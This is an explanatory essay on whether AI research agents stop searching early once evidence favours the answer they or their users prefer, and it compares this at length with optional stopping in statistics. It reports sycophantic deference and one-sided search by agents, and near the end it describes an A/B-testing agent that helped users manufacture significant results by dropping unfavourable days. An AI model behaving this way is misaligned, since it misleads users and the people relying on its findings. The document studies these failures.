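# Do research agents stop searching when they find the answer they favour? Early stopping and its parallel with optional stopping in statistics

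## How a research agent searches and decides to stop

A research agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers. Given a question, it writes search queries, opens some of the documents that come back, and repeats this until it decides to stop and write an answer, usually a report with citations. OpenAI and Google both sell such agents under the name "deep research".

Users rarely think about an agent's decision to stop searching, because the finished report gives little sign of it. A report with ten sound citations looks the same whether the agent stopped because the evidence had settled the question or because the tenth document happened to agree with the answer the user hoped for. The second case resembles optional stopping in statistics, where a researcher looks at the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. Testing whether agents do something similar first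 requires a fairly exact description of how they search.

### The search loop

The agent turns the user's question into a query and sends it to a search engine, which returns a list of documents with a snippet of text from each. Every document on that list counts as surfaced. The agent can then open a document, which means reading it in full. OpenAI's developer guide lists searching, opening a page, and finding a passage within a page as separate actions. The returned text becomes part of the search record, and the agent uses that record to either write another query or answer.

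*DRNoise*, a benchmark that plants one false document among the documents an agent can search, has a compact notation for this loop. In *DRNoise* (2026), $H_t$ is the history after $t$ searches: the question, the queries and all the text returned. A policy $\pi$ reads the history and picks the next move $u_t$, which is either a query or "stop":

$$u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad u_t \in \{\text{queries}\} \cup \{\text{stop}\}.$$

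The policy is a set of probabilities, so the same history can lead to different moves on different runs. After a query, the search tool returns some text $x_{t+1}$ and the history grows to $H_{t+1} = (H_t, u_t, x_{t+1})$. After "stop", the search is over. If that happens after $\tau$ searches, an answer rule $\rho$ turns the final history $H_\tau$ into an answer. A budget $B$ caps the number of searches, so $0 \le \tau \le B$. (An agent with $\tau = 0$ has answered from memory.)

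The stopping rule determines whether the search ends or continues, based on the search so far. Part of the rule is in the model, as the probability $\pi(\text{stop} \mid H_t)$, and part may be outside it, in the budget or in a program that supervises the agent.

Even a modest chance of stopping at each step adds up over several steps. Suppose the document that would overturn a wrong answer is three searches away, and the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each search. It reaches the document with probability $0.8^3$, or about 51%. Raising the budget from 10 searches to 100 doesn't help the other 49% of runs, because the agent stops before it reaches the document. *DRNoise* derives the general failure rate as $1-(1-s)^m$, where $s$ is the probability of stopping before each search and $m$ is the number of searches remaining, assuming the agent always answers correctly if it completes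 them all.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop more finely, into writing a query, retrieving a set of documents, picking from that set and deciding whether to stop. Every step except retrieval depends directly on the history. An early document that favours one answer can therefore lead the agent to write similar queries, pick similar documents and stop before it finds any opposing ones.

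### One search, three faults

Suppose a user tells a research agent they are convinced that a certain supplement improves sleep, and asks whether it does. The log below and the trials in it are fictional.

| Search | Query | Document the agent opens | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | supplement sleep | Magazine article that mentions "studies" but names none | None |
| 2 | supplement sleep trial | Trial of 40 people, who slept 20 minutes longer than a placebo group | For |
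| 3 | supplement sleep placebo comparison | Trial of similar size and quality, no difference from placebo | Against |
| 4 | supplement sleep systematic review | Review of nine trials, average gain of 3 minutes, not distinguishable from zero | Against |

An agent that runs all four searches and answers "probably not, or very little" has done a decent job.

The agent could stop after search 1 and reply that the evidence is unclear. It would have no basis for even that reply, because nothing it has read bears on the question. The error would be stopping with too little evidence, and it wouldn't favour any particular answer.

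Or it could quit after search 2 and tell the user that yes, the supplement works, with an accurate citation to the trial. This looks like stopping at the first support for the user's view, but an agent that stops after any trial could produce the same log. Swapping rows 2 and 3 would help distinguish the two. If the agent now meets the negative trial first and promptly answers "no", it was stopping early whatever the trial found. If it instead keeps searching until it finds a favourable trial, the direction of the evidence is influencing when it stops.

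A third agent searches for "supplement sleep benefits", then "how the supplement improves sleep", then "supplement sleep success stories", and opens a dozen documents, nearly all favourable. Although it reads three times as much as the sensible agent, its queries could hardly return anything but support, so almost any stopping rule would lead it to conclude that the supplement improves sleep.

The last two are hard to tell apart from the reports alone, because both reports cite real documents that support their claims. Xiao and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell from a report whether its slant came from what the search surfaced, what the agent picked or when it stopped.

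### Premature and direction-dependent stopping

Premature stopping means answering before the evidence found is sufficient, whichever answer that evidence supports. *RIVO* (2026), a paper on redirecting deep-research agents whose searches have become unproductive, offers a workable test of sufficiency. A judge compares the evidence collected so far with the known correct answer. The agent may stop once the evidence supports every essential claim in that answer, but should continue while any essential part is unsupported or ambiguous. The agent's guesses do not count as evidence, so an agent that guesses correctly without sufficient evidence has still stopped prematurely.

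*DRNoise* has a stricter criterion for questions whose answers follow from records. The evidence identifies the answer only when the facts found leave exactly one answer possible, so refuting a wrong answer is not enough. One of its tasks asks which supplier both held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. A record of one late delivery rules out that supplier, but the others all remain possible.

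Both tests need an evaluator who already knows the answer. The sleep question has no answer key, and a review of nine trials with an average gain of 3 minutes might satisfy one careful reader and not another. Measurements of premature stopping are most reliable when the answer is short and checkable.

Direction-dependent stopping is a different property, and it does not require anyone to say how much evidence is enough. It concerns the favoured answer, meaning the answer the agent expects or the one its user has said they believe or want. Take a history $H$ in which the evidence is so far balanced. Add to it either a document $e^{+}$ for the favoured answer or an equally strong document $e^{-}$ against it. Equally strong means that if $e^{+}$ is five times as probable when the favoured answer is true as when it is false, then $e^{-}$ is five times as probable when it is false. Now compare

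$$p_{\text{for}} = \pi(\text{stop} \mid H, e^{+}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{against}} = \pi(\text{stop} \mid H, e^{-}).$$

Stopping is direction-dependent when $p_{\text{for}} > p_{\text{against}}$, meaning the agent is more likely to stop after a result that supports its favoured answer than after one that opposes it. An agent with both probabilities at 0.6 tends to stop early, but the direction of the result makes no difference. If $p_{\text{for}}$ is 0.10 and $p_{\text{against}}$ is 0.02, the agent tends to search for a long time but is still five times as likely to stop after a supporting result as after an opposing one.

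If an agent has already found three favourable trials, a fourth nearly settles the question, while a negative one reopens it. Any sensible agent would therefore stop more often after the favourable result. A fair test of whether agents stop when they find the answer they favour must either start from evenly balanced evidence or reverse the whole history, so that three trials for the answer become three against it.

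The definition also assumes that the agent's decision to stop depends on the evidence, and sometimes it doesn't. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write software documentation, cites earlier work in which models stopped on superficial cues, such as the number of turns, without checking whether they had found the decisive fact. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested mainly small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents that were told their search budget stopped at the deadline. One model, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier when given explicit permission to answer without evidence, but its decision to stop still didn't depend on what it had found. Such an agent can often stop prematurely even when $p_{\text{for}}$ equals $p_{\text{against}}$, so a high rate of premature stopping is not by itself evidence of a bias towards the favoured answer.

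### Expected answers and preferred answers

The favoured answer may be one the agent expects or one the user prefers. Here, an agent expects an answer if it would already give that answer more probability than the alternatives, whether because of its training or because of something it found early in the search. A user prefers an answer if they have said that they believe it or would like it to be true. Researchers call a model's tendency to adapt to its user's stated view sycophancy, and *DRNoise* distinguishes this from deference to a claim in a retrieved document. The benchmark studies only deference, which can shorten a search even when the user has stated no opinion. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it.

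An agent's expectation about the answer can be a good reason to stop sooner, but its preference for an answer can't, so the two need different standards. For example, suppose an agent stops once it is 95% sure either way, and each trial it finds favours one side by a factor of five.

Suppose the agent starts with a well-founded expectation of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, that the supplement works. One favourable trial raises the odds to 20 to 1, just over 95%, and the agent stops. One unfavourable trial lowers them to 4 to 5, about 44%, and the agent has to continue. This is direction-dependent stopping by the definition above, but nothing is wrong with it, because the agent applied the same threshold to both answers and only started nearer to one of them.

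Now suppose the agent starts at even odds and the user says they are convinced. One favourable trial takes the agent to 83%, and one unfavourable trial takes it to 17%. Neither is enough to stop on, so the agent should keep searching in both cases. If it stops after the favourable trial, it has substituted the user's conviction for further evidence.

The model's 80% should be calibrated, meaning that answers to which it assigns 80% probability turn out right about 80% of the time. If the expectation came from a document found earlier in the same search, that document is already in the history and must not be counted again. A user's hope that the supplement works should not change the odds, but a user's stated belief sometimes carries information. A sleep physician who says that the supplement works has presumably seen patients take it, so that belief should be included in the odds once, at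 its proper weight, like any other evidence.

The research model probably receives whatever the user says. OpenAI offers developers sample instructions for a smaller model that rewrites the user's request before the research starts. Under these instructions, the smaller model must include every detail the user gave and phrase the request in the first person. If it follows them, it would presumably pass on a statement such as "I'm convinced it helps".

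### Who sets the limits

In current products, the model largely decides when to stop. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced the two current versions of Google's agent in April. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the agent determines how much searching and reading a request needs. A typical task takes around 80 search queries and costs $1 to $3, while the more thorough Max version may use up to about 160 queries, at $3 to $7. The only hard limit on a task in the documentation is 60 minutes, and most tasks should finish within 20. Users can edit the research plan before the agent starts, but Google lists no setting for the number of searches.

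OpenAI gives users more influence over the search. *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that they can change the plan, interrupt the agent to adjust its focus, and restrict it to websites they choose, while their subscription determines how many tasks they can run. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) adds that since 9 September deep research has also been available in ChatGPT Work and Codex, where users can steer it as it runs. These controls are useful, but they also let users cause the third fault themselves. If someone limits the supplement search to the manufacturer's website, the report will be one-sided even if the agent is fair.

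Developers who build on OpenAI's models have had a more direct control, a setting called max_tool_calls that caps the total number of searches and other tool uses. OpenAI's guide describes it as the main way to limit cost and delay. The guide may be out of date, because it covers o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed the June 2025 versions of both for shutdown on 23 July 2026. Like Google's 60-minute limit, the setting can make an agent stop too early but cannot keep it searching after it finds the first favourable trial.

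Researchers have built external software that keeps agents working. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), the agent tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after a single shallow pass, and a supervising loop sent it back to work. In one run, the loop kept the agent from stopping because the agent's chosen candidate scored no better than the baseline after accounting for random variation.

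*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) uses a controller that monitors the search and decides whether to continue, intervene or stop. Its essential condition for stopping is that new searches have found almost no new documents over many rounds. This condition doesn't depend on which answer the documents support, so a favoured answer should be less likely to end the search early. It might not catch the agent that searches only for the supplement's benefits, because that agent will also run out of new documents.

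## Optional stopping in statistics, and the dispute over whether it matters

Since at least the 1940s, statisticians have studied stopping rules that depend on the results. They agree that such optional stopping makes an ordinary significance test produce false positives more often than it should. Many conclude that an honest analysis must account for the stopping rule. Others conclude that significance tests are a poor measure of evidence, and that the data provide the same evidence whatever made the researcher stop.

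### Why repeated looks inflate the error

Suppose a researcher tests whether a supplement improves sleep. The null hypothesis is that it has no effect. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one the researcher got. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is at most 0.05. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, isolate the property that makes the convention useful. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

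$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

A researcher who tests a useless supplement at the 0.05 threshold therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, meaning a significant result where there is no effect.

That guarantee covers one test, on a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. Suppose the researcher instead tests after 50 people, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise recruits 50 more and tests all 100. Some useless supplements look good at 50 people and would have looked ordinary at 100. Others look ordinary at 50 and good at 100. A researcher who tests only once, at either point, makes only one of these mistakes, but a researcher who looks twice makes both. The chance of a false positive rises to about 8.3%. (Two tests on entirely separate samples would give 9.75%. The increase is smaller here because the second test reuses the first 50 people.)

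In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out how the chance of a false positive grows with each extra look at the data. Mathematicians already knew what would happen if a researcher went on testing for ever, but not how likely a significant result was within, say, the first 50 tests. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives some of their figures for equally spaced looks at an uncorrected 5% threshold. The chance of a false positive is 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. For ten looks it is nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also calculated that a researcher who plans ten looks and wants an overall error rate of 5% would need a p-value threshold of 0.0107 at each look.

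### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

With no limit on the number of looks, even a useless supplement is certain to produce a significant result eventually. The reason is easier to see with the z-score, which is the average effect in the sample divided by its standard error. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. As the sample grows, the average effect of a useless supplement shrinks towards zero, but its standard error shrinks just as fast, so the z-score keeps wandering with a typical size of about 1.

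When the sample has grown a hundredfold, 99% of the data are new, and the z-score is almost independent of its earlier value. Tests at 100 people, 10,000 people, a million people and so on are therefore nearly independent, each with a 5% chance of a significant result, and a researcher who keeps testing is bound to get one eventually. A stricter threshold only delays this, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the z-score after $n$ observations will come close to $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$ infinitely often, and that expression grows without limit.

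In 1954 the statistician Frank Anscombe called this "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion", and *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013) uses his phrase to explain the problem. In *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), a former colleague of the Bayesian statistician I. J. Good recounts Good's joke that a researcher who relies on significance tests can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead.

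Good didn't think the cheat was practical, though. In a remark that Science 2.0 reprints, he noted that the iterated logarithm grows so slowly that a researcher who wanted to be reasonably sure of a z-score of 3 would have to sample for billions of years. The formula supports this, because $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$ doesn't reach 3 until $n$ is about $10^{39}$. Even at the 5% threshold, it would take tens of billions of looks for 95% of researchers to get a false positive. This estimate assumes that every further tenfold increase in looks cuts the share who have not yet had one by about a quarter, as the increase from 100 to 1,000 looks does (from 62.6% to 47.0%). But a researcher can nearly triple the error rate with only five looks.

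### What researchers do in practice

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated research habits familiar to psychologists. They drew random data for two groups with no real difference between them and counted how often a researcher would find one anyway. In the mildest case, the researcher collects 20 observations per group, tests for a difference, and adds 10 more per group only if the result isn't significant. This gave false positives in 7.7% of 15,000 simulated samples.

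In further simulations, the researcher started with 10 or 20 observations per group, tested at regular intervals, and gave up once each group had 50.

| Observations added per group between tests | False positives, starting with 10 per group | False positives, starting with 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 10.4% |

Even the most restrained researcher in this table has twice the nominal error rate. Simmons and colleagues also plotted one simulated study to show that an effect that is significant in a small sample can lose significance in a larger one, contrary to a common intuition.

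Two other habits they examined produced more false positives than optional stopping. Choosing between two outcome measures gave 9.5% false positives, and being free to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four of the freedoms they simulated got a false positive 60.7% of the time. To show that this could happen with real people, they had 20 students each listen to one of two songs. Using such freedoms, they obtained a significant result (p = 0.040) that hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students nearly a year and a half younger.

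Their remedy for optional stopping is that researchers should decide when to stop before they start collecting data, and report the rule. The rule can be arbitrary, such as collecting as many observations as possible before the end of the semester, because the semester's end date doesn't depend on the results.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed behavioural scientists about questionable research practices and gave them incentives to answer truthfully. Simmons and colleagues, who cited the survey before its publication in 2012, reported that about 70% of respondents admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data on the basis of interim results. The figure includes anyone who had ever done so, so it doesn't show how many published findings are affected. It doesn't imply dishonesty either, because many of the colleagues with whom Simmons and his co-authors discussed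 the practice believed that its effect on false positives was trivial.

### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

Suppose twelve people try the supplement on one night and a placebo on another, and nine of them sleep better with the supplement. One researcher might have planned to test twelve people. Another might have planned to keep testing until three people had slept better with the placebo, which happened with the twelfth person.

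The two researchers have the same record but different p-values. Each calculates the probability of a result at least this favourable to the supplement if it does nothing, meaning each person is equally likely to sleep better with the supplement or the placebo. For the first researcher, this is the probability that at least nine people out of twelve would do better with the supplement, which is 0.073. For the second, it is the probability that it would take at least twelve people to find three who did better with the placebo, which is 0.033. Only the second researcher's result is significant at the 0.05 level.

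Now let $\theta$ be the probability that a person sleeps better with the supplement. The probability of the result is

$$220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3 \quad \text{under the first plan,} \qquad 55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3 \quad \text{under the second.}$$

The numbers 220 and 55 count the orders in which the results could have arrived under each plan. They don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out when we compare two values of it. The result is about 4.8 times as probable if $\theta$ is 3/4 as if it is 1/2, whichever plan the researcher followed. This number is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

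According to the likelihood principle, two sets of data carry the same evidence about $\theta$ if their probabilities, as functions of $\theta$, differ only by a constant factor. Anyone who accepts this principle must treat the two researchers alike. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage drew the general conclusion in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation" (quoted in *p-value peeking and estimating extrema*, 2020). Anscombe, who had warned about foregone conclusions, came to blame the significance test rather than the stopping. In *Sequential Medical Trials* (1963), a review of a book by Armitage, he argued that error rates of the kind Armitage used are the wrong tool for interpreting data and that statisticians should follow the likelihood principle instead.

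The p-value also depends, awkwardly, on things that never happened. Chugg and colleagues imagine a trial of 50 patients with a p-value of 0.10. The researchers tell their boss only that the result is promising but not conclusive, and the boss offers to pay for another 30 patients. Then the boss learns the actual p-value, is disappointed, and withdraws the offer. The trial has ended at 50 patients, as planned, yet the p-value is no longer valid, because with different results the boss would have kept the offer open and the trial would have continued to 80. To interpret the data from these 50 patients, a statistician would need to know what the boss would have done if the results had been different.

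The statistician John Pratt made the same complaint in a story about measuring instruments. An engineer measures some voltages, all below 10, and a statistician analyses them. The statistician then discovers that the voltmeter reads no higher than 10 and says the analysis must change. The engineer explains that she would have switched to a high-range meter if she had needed one, so the original analysis can stand. The next day she finds that the high-range meter was broken, and the statistician asks for a new analysis. She protests that she learned exactly what she would have learned with a working meter.

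The likelihood principle can also be derived from two weaker principles, as Allan Birnbaum showed in 1962. The first is that a sufficient summary, meaning one that captures all the information in the data about $\theta$, also captures all the evidence. The second is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence depends only on the one the researcher actually ran. Both seem reasonable to many frequentists, the statisticians who judge methods by their long-run error rates, but the likelihood principle rules out p-values as measures of evidence. Some critics dispute the proof. Lindsey (1997) raises a related difficulty: a statistician can't tell which summary of the data is sufficient without knowing which quantities were random, and that depends on the design.

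### What peeking does to Bayesian odds

Most people who ignore the stopping rule do so on Bayesian grounds. A Bayesian starts with prior odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get posterior odds. If a hypothesis allows many possible effect sizes, the Bayesian averages the likelihood over them, weighted by a prior distribution. The resulting ratio is called a Bayes factor.

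In 2014, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used simulations to test whether posterior odds keep their meaning under optional stopping. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes his set-up. The true effect was zero in half of the 40,000 simulated studies, and in the other half it was drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Each study continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or it had 25 observations. Among the studies that ended at odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the null hypothesis, the null hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as its rival, as it should have been. The results looked the same as those from studies with a fixed sample.

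The simulation gave this result because, with even prior odds, every possible record that ends at odds of 10 to 1 is ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Peeking affects which records end at those odds, but each of them has the same ratio, so the whole collection must have it too.

The Bayes factor also explains why a Bayesian isn't impressed by a significant result from a very long search. In Rouder's example, a z-score of $z$ after $n$ observations gives odds against the null hypothesis of

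$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\exp\left(\frac{n z^2}{2(n+1)}\right).$$

A barely significant result, with $z = 1.96$, from 10 observations gives odds of 1.7 to 1 against the null hypothesis. The same $z$ gives odds in favour of the null hypothesis of 1.5 to 1 from 100 observations and 4.6 to 1 from 1,000. An effect of the size expected under the prior would have been much more obvious after 1,000 observations. A researcher who samples for a very long time to get $p = 0.05$ has therefore collected evidence that the effect is zero or tiny.

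### The 1/k bound

A serious objection to the likelihood principle is that evidence against a null hypothesis seems to show nothing if the researcher was certain to find it whether or not the hypothesis was true. If so, the principle must be wrong, because it gives this evidence the same weight as the same data from a reliable experiment.

This would be fatal if a determined researcher could get any likelihood ratio they liked. They can't. Suppose that hypothesis $P$ is true and its rival $Q$ is false, and the researcher computes the likelihood ratio in favour of $Q$ after every observation, hoping that it reaches some number $k$. Write $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the probability of a record $x$ under each hypothesis. Consider all the records on which the ratio reaches $k$ for the first time at the last observation. On each of them $q(x) \ge k\,p(x)$, which means that $p(x) \le q(x)/k$. Adding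 up over all these records, whatever their length, gives

$$P(\text{the ratio ever reaches } k) = \sum_x p(x) \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_x q(x) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The last step works because no record in the collection is the beginning of another. This makes the records mutually exclusive, so their probabilities under $Q$ add up to at most 1.

D. F. Kerridge published a bound of this kind in 1963, and Jean Ville had proved a more general inequality in 1939. It holds however often the researcher looks and however long they continue. A ratio of 20 in favour of a false hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of ever appearing, whereas a p-value below 0.05 has a 53% chance of appearing within 1,000 looks. Chugg and colleagues explain the difference through gambling. If $P$ is true, the likelihood ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game, and no clever choice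 of when to quit makes a fair game profitable. (E-values extend the same guarantee to problems where an ordinary likelihood ratio is not available.)

This protection requires stronger evidence. The ratio of 4.8 from the twelve sleepers limits the chance of being misled only to 21%, although one of the two researchers could have reported a significant result. A researcher who stops at a ratio of 3 may be misled up to a third of the time.

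The bound limits how often a researcher can be misled, but the actual rate below that limit still depends on when they stop. Sanborn and Hills made this point about Bayesian tests in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* and suggested ways to control the effect. Rouder was replying to this paper, and argued that they were judging Bayesian statistics as if it were frequentist statistics. The remaining disagreement is about how to interpret a result, not about the mathematics. Frequentists count how often a procedure misleads people as part of what its result is worth, while followers of the likelihood principle consider that rate useful for planning an experiment but irrelevant once the data are in.

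### Where the defence fails

The argument for ignoring the stopping rule assumes that the rule depends only on the recorded data. Suppose the researcher sees each sleeper's result before writing it down, and ends the study at the first unfavourable one without recording it. The record contains three favourable results. Comparing $\theta = 3/4$ with $\theta = 1/2$ as before, each favourable result multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so the record gives about 3.4. But the stopping is also evidence, and the record omits it. Anyone who knows why the study ended knows that the fourth result was unfavourable, which halves the ratio to 1.7.

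Leaving out unfavourable results does more damage. If the researcher keeps testing people and writes down only the favourable results, the ratio passes 25 after eight entries, and eight favourable results will eventually turn up even if the supplement is useless. The 1/k bound does not hold here because it applies to the full sequence of results, and this record is a selection from it.

The derivation also assumed that the true hypothesis $P$ gives a definite probability to every record. In the twelve-person example, "The supplement has no effect" does this because it sets $\theta$ at exactly 1/2. "The supplement doesn't help, and may do harm" covers many values of $\theta$, so a Bayesian has to average over them. The bound then holds on average across those values, but it may fail for some of them.

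The prior also matters. Some Bayesians use a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every effect size from minus infinity to plus infinity. The weights add up to infinity, so this isn't a probability distribution, and statisticians call it an improper prior. With normally distributed data and a flat prior on the effect, the posterior probability that the effect is positive exceeds 97.5% whenever the z-score exceeds 1.96. A researcher who keeps collecting data on a useless supplement until the z-score passes 1.96 is certain to get there eventually, for the same reason that a significant p-value is certain.

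A proper prior, whose weights add up to 1, does better. If real effects vary as the prior assumes, then among researchers who stop on reaching 97.5%, no more than 2.5% will be wrong. But this is an average across effects. With a smooth prior, a researcher studying a supplement whose true effect is very slightly negative can be almost certain to reach a 97.5% probability of a positive effect eventually. Bayesians reply that anyone who held that prior had already judged an effect so close to zero to be very unlikely. People who take "no effect" seriously should give it its own share of the prior probability, as Rouder did, and the 1/k bound then limits their risk of being misled.

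All of this depends on the researcher believing the prior, and de Heide and Grünwald argue that most don't. Psychologists who use Bayes factors usually take a default prior from a textbook or a software package. One popular default gives effect sizes a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve that puts a lot of probability on very large effects. In de Heide and Grünwald's example, corn normally grows to two metres, and the standard version of this prior gives more than a one-in-twenty chance that a new fertiliser will add at least six metres.

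They tested how this affects optional stopping by simulating wheat that grows to one metre with the old fertiliser. When they drew the effects of the new fertiliser from the Cauchy prior, the posterior odds stayed accurate despite the peeking, as Rouder would expect. They then reran the simulation with the average height under the new fertiliser set at 1.3 metres, a believable improvement. With a fixed sample, the odds were somewhat inaccurate. When each study stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, the odds were much less accurate, and studies that stopped early overstated the evidence. Other plausible heights gave similar results. A slightly wrong prior, the only kind most researchers have, therefore does more harm with optional stopping than without it.

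Some default priors don't specify what a Bayesian who looks at the results early should compute. Suppose a researcher plans to treat 40 pots of wheat with various doses of fertiliser and looks at the results after 23. A common default prior for regression depends on the doses in the experiment, so it is unclear whether to use the prior for 23 pots or the one for 40. The two can give different answers, and neither represents what anyone believed about fertiliser beforehand.

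De Heide and Grünwald also tested whether their colleagues believed their own priors. Jeffreys' prior, a standard prior for the bias of a coin, makes it about ten times as probable that the coin lands almost always on one side as that it is almost exactly fair. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs a dollar in the second. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use the prior whether they would take the bet, and most said no.

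### What both sides accept

Both sides criticize a researcher who tests 20 people per group, finds no significant effect, adds 10 more per group, and reports $p = 0.04$ as if the plan had always been 30. A frequentist will object that this procedure has a false-positive rate of 7.7%. A Bayesian won't care about that rate, but will agree that the reported p-value is wrong, because 0.04 would be correct only if the sample size had been fixed at 30 per group from the start.

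The same goes for Bayesian tools that assume a fixed sample. According to de Heide and Grünwald, Jeffreys' prior is acceptable for testing a coin when the number of tosses is fixed in advance, but not when stopping depends on a more complicated rule. Rouder recommended optional stopping to his fellow psychologists but still suggested that they might state their plan before collecting data. But to correct a misleading report, a frequentist reader needs to know the stopping rule, including what the researcher would have done if the results had been different, while a Bayesian reader needs a credible prior and every result the researcher saw, including those left out of the report.

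## Where the comparison with research agents holds and where it fails

The case for treating an agent's early stop like a researcher's optional stopping rests on three premises:

1. The documents an agent opens play the part of observations in an experiment.
2. The agent is more likely to stop when those documents favour one particular answer.
3. People read the verdict as if the agent had fixed the amount of reading beforehand.

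If all three premises are true, agents report the favoured answer too often, as a small example shows. But real searches depart from every premise, and some of these departures bias the answer more than the stopping rule does.

### A search of ten documents

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, and the agent favours X. It opens at most 10 documents, each equally likely to support X or Y, independently of the others. The documents therefore provide no evidence about which answer is right, and if the agent answers X more often than Y, the stopping rule must be the cause. When the agent stops, it gives whichever answer is ahead by at least two documents, or reports a tie if neither is.

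| Stopping rule | Verdict X | Verdict Y | Tie | Documents read, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read exactly 10 | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 10 |
| Stop when X leads by 2 | 54.9% | 32.2% | 12.9% | 6.8 |
| Stop when either answer leads by 2 | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.1% | 3.9 |

Stopping early only when X leads by two raises X's share of verdicts from 37.7% to 54.9%. The extra 17.2 points come from runs in which X reaches that lead but would have lost it by the tenth document. About two-thirds of those runs would have ended in a tie, and the rest in a verdict for Y.

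The agent that stops for either answer reads the least, and it gives a definite verdict in 97% of runs even though its documents contain no information. That makes it a bad researcher, but it errs equally towards X and Y. Early stopping biases the result only if the agent stops more readily for one side.

A bigger budget makes the one-sided agent worse. With a cap of 100 documents instead of 10, it answers X in 84.2% of runs and Y in 15.2%, while an agent that reads exactly 100 answers X in 46.0%. With no cap, it would always eventually answer X, just as a researcher who keeps testing without limit always eventually gets a significant result.

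### Why the lead balances and the average doesn't

If each document for X counts as +1 and each document for Y as −1, X's expected lead at the end of a search under the one-sided rule is exactly 0, even though X wins far more often than Y. In the same searches, however, the average score of the documents read in a run has an expected value of about +0.25.

Each document is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one, so no stopping rule changes the lead's expected value. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove more generally that the expected total is the true mean multiplied by the expected number of draws. Here the true mean is 0. In the ten-document search, the 54.9% of runs that stop for X all end with a lead of exactly 2. The other 45.1% end with Y ahead by 2.4 on average, counting ties as 0, so the average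 lead across all runs is 0.

The average score doesn't cancel, because dividing by the number of documents makes a short search look stronger than a long one. A lead of 2 after two documents is an average of +1, while a lead of 2 after ten is only +0.2. Runs that stop for X read 4.2 documents on average and have an average score of +0.66. The others always read all ten, and their average is −0.24. Weighted by how often each happens, these come to +0.25. Shin and colleagues give the exact relation:

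$$\text{bias of the average} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{average score},\ \text{number of documents read})}{\text{expected number of documents read}}.$$

The covariance is negative, about −1.71, because shorter searches tend to have higher averages. Reversing the sign and dividing by the 6.83 documents in a typical run gives the +0.25. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) describes the same pattern more generally for searches with a cap: the average is too high in runs that cross the line, too low in runs that hit the cap, and too high overall.

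A simpler stopping rule can also tilt the evidence severely. In one example from Shin and colleagues, sampling stops at the first success. If an agent similarly reads until it finds one favourable document, and half of all documents are favourable, the favourable share of its reading will average 69%.

An auditor who pooled the documents from a thousand runs of the one-sided agent could easily miss this. The nearly 7,000 documents would be split about evenly between X and Y, so the auditor would conclude that the agent reads fairly. The problem appears only when each report counts as one result, which is how a user who asks a question once will treat it. Asking again doesn't help, because a user who runs the agent 100 times and takes the most common verdict will get X about 99% of the time.

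### When the observations really are observations

Some agents analyse experiments instead of reading documents, and in their work optional stopping can literally occur. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to retrieve and check the results of A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. Code computes every number in the agent's formal reports, so the model can't invent a result, but it can still choose which results to retrieve.

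In some sessions, the agent helped people who wanted a positive result by recommending tricks such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked whether the new version had produced a statistically significant result in any seven-day period. Others named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked the agent for a valid reason to remove it. These requests occasionally worked, but Daley and colleagues don't say how often, so the paper shows that the problem exists at a large company but not how common it is.

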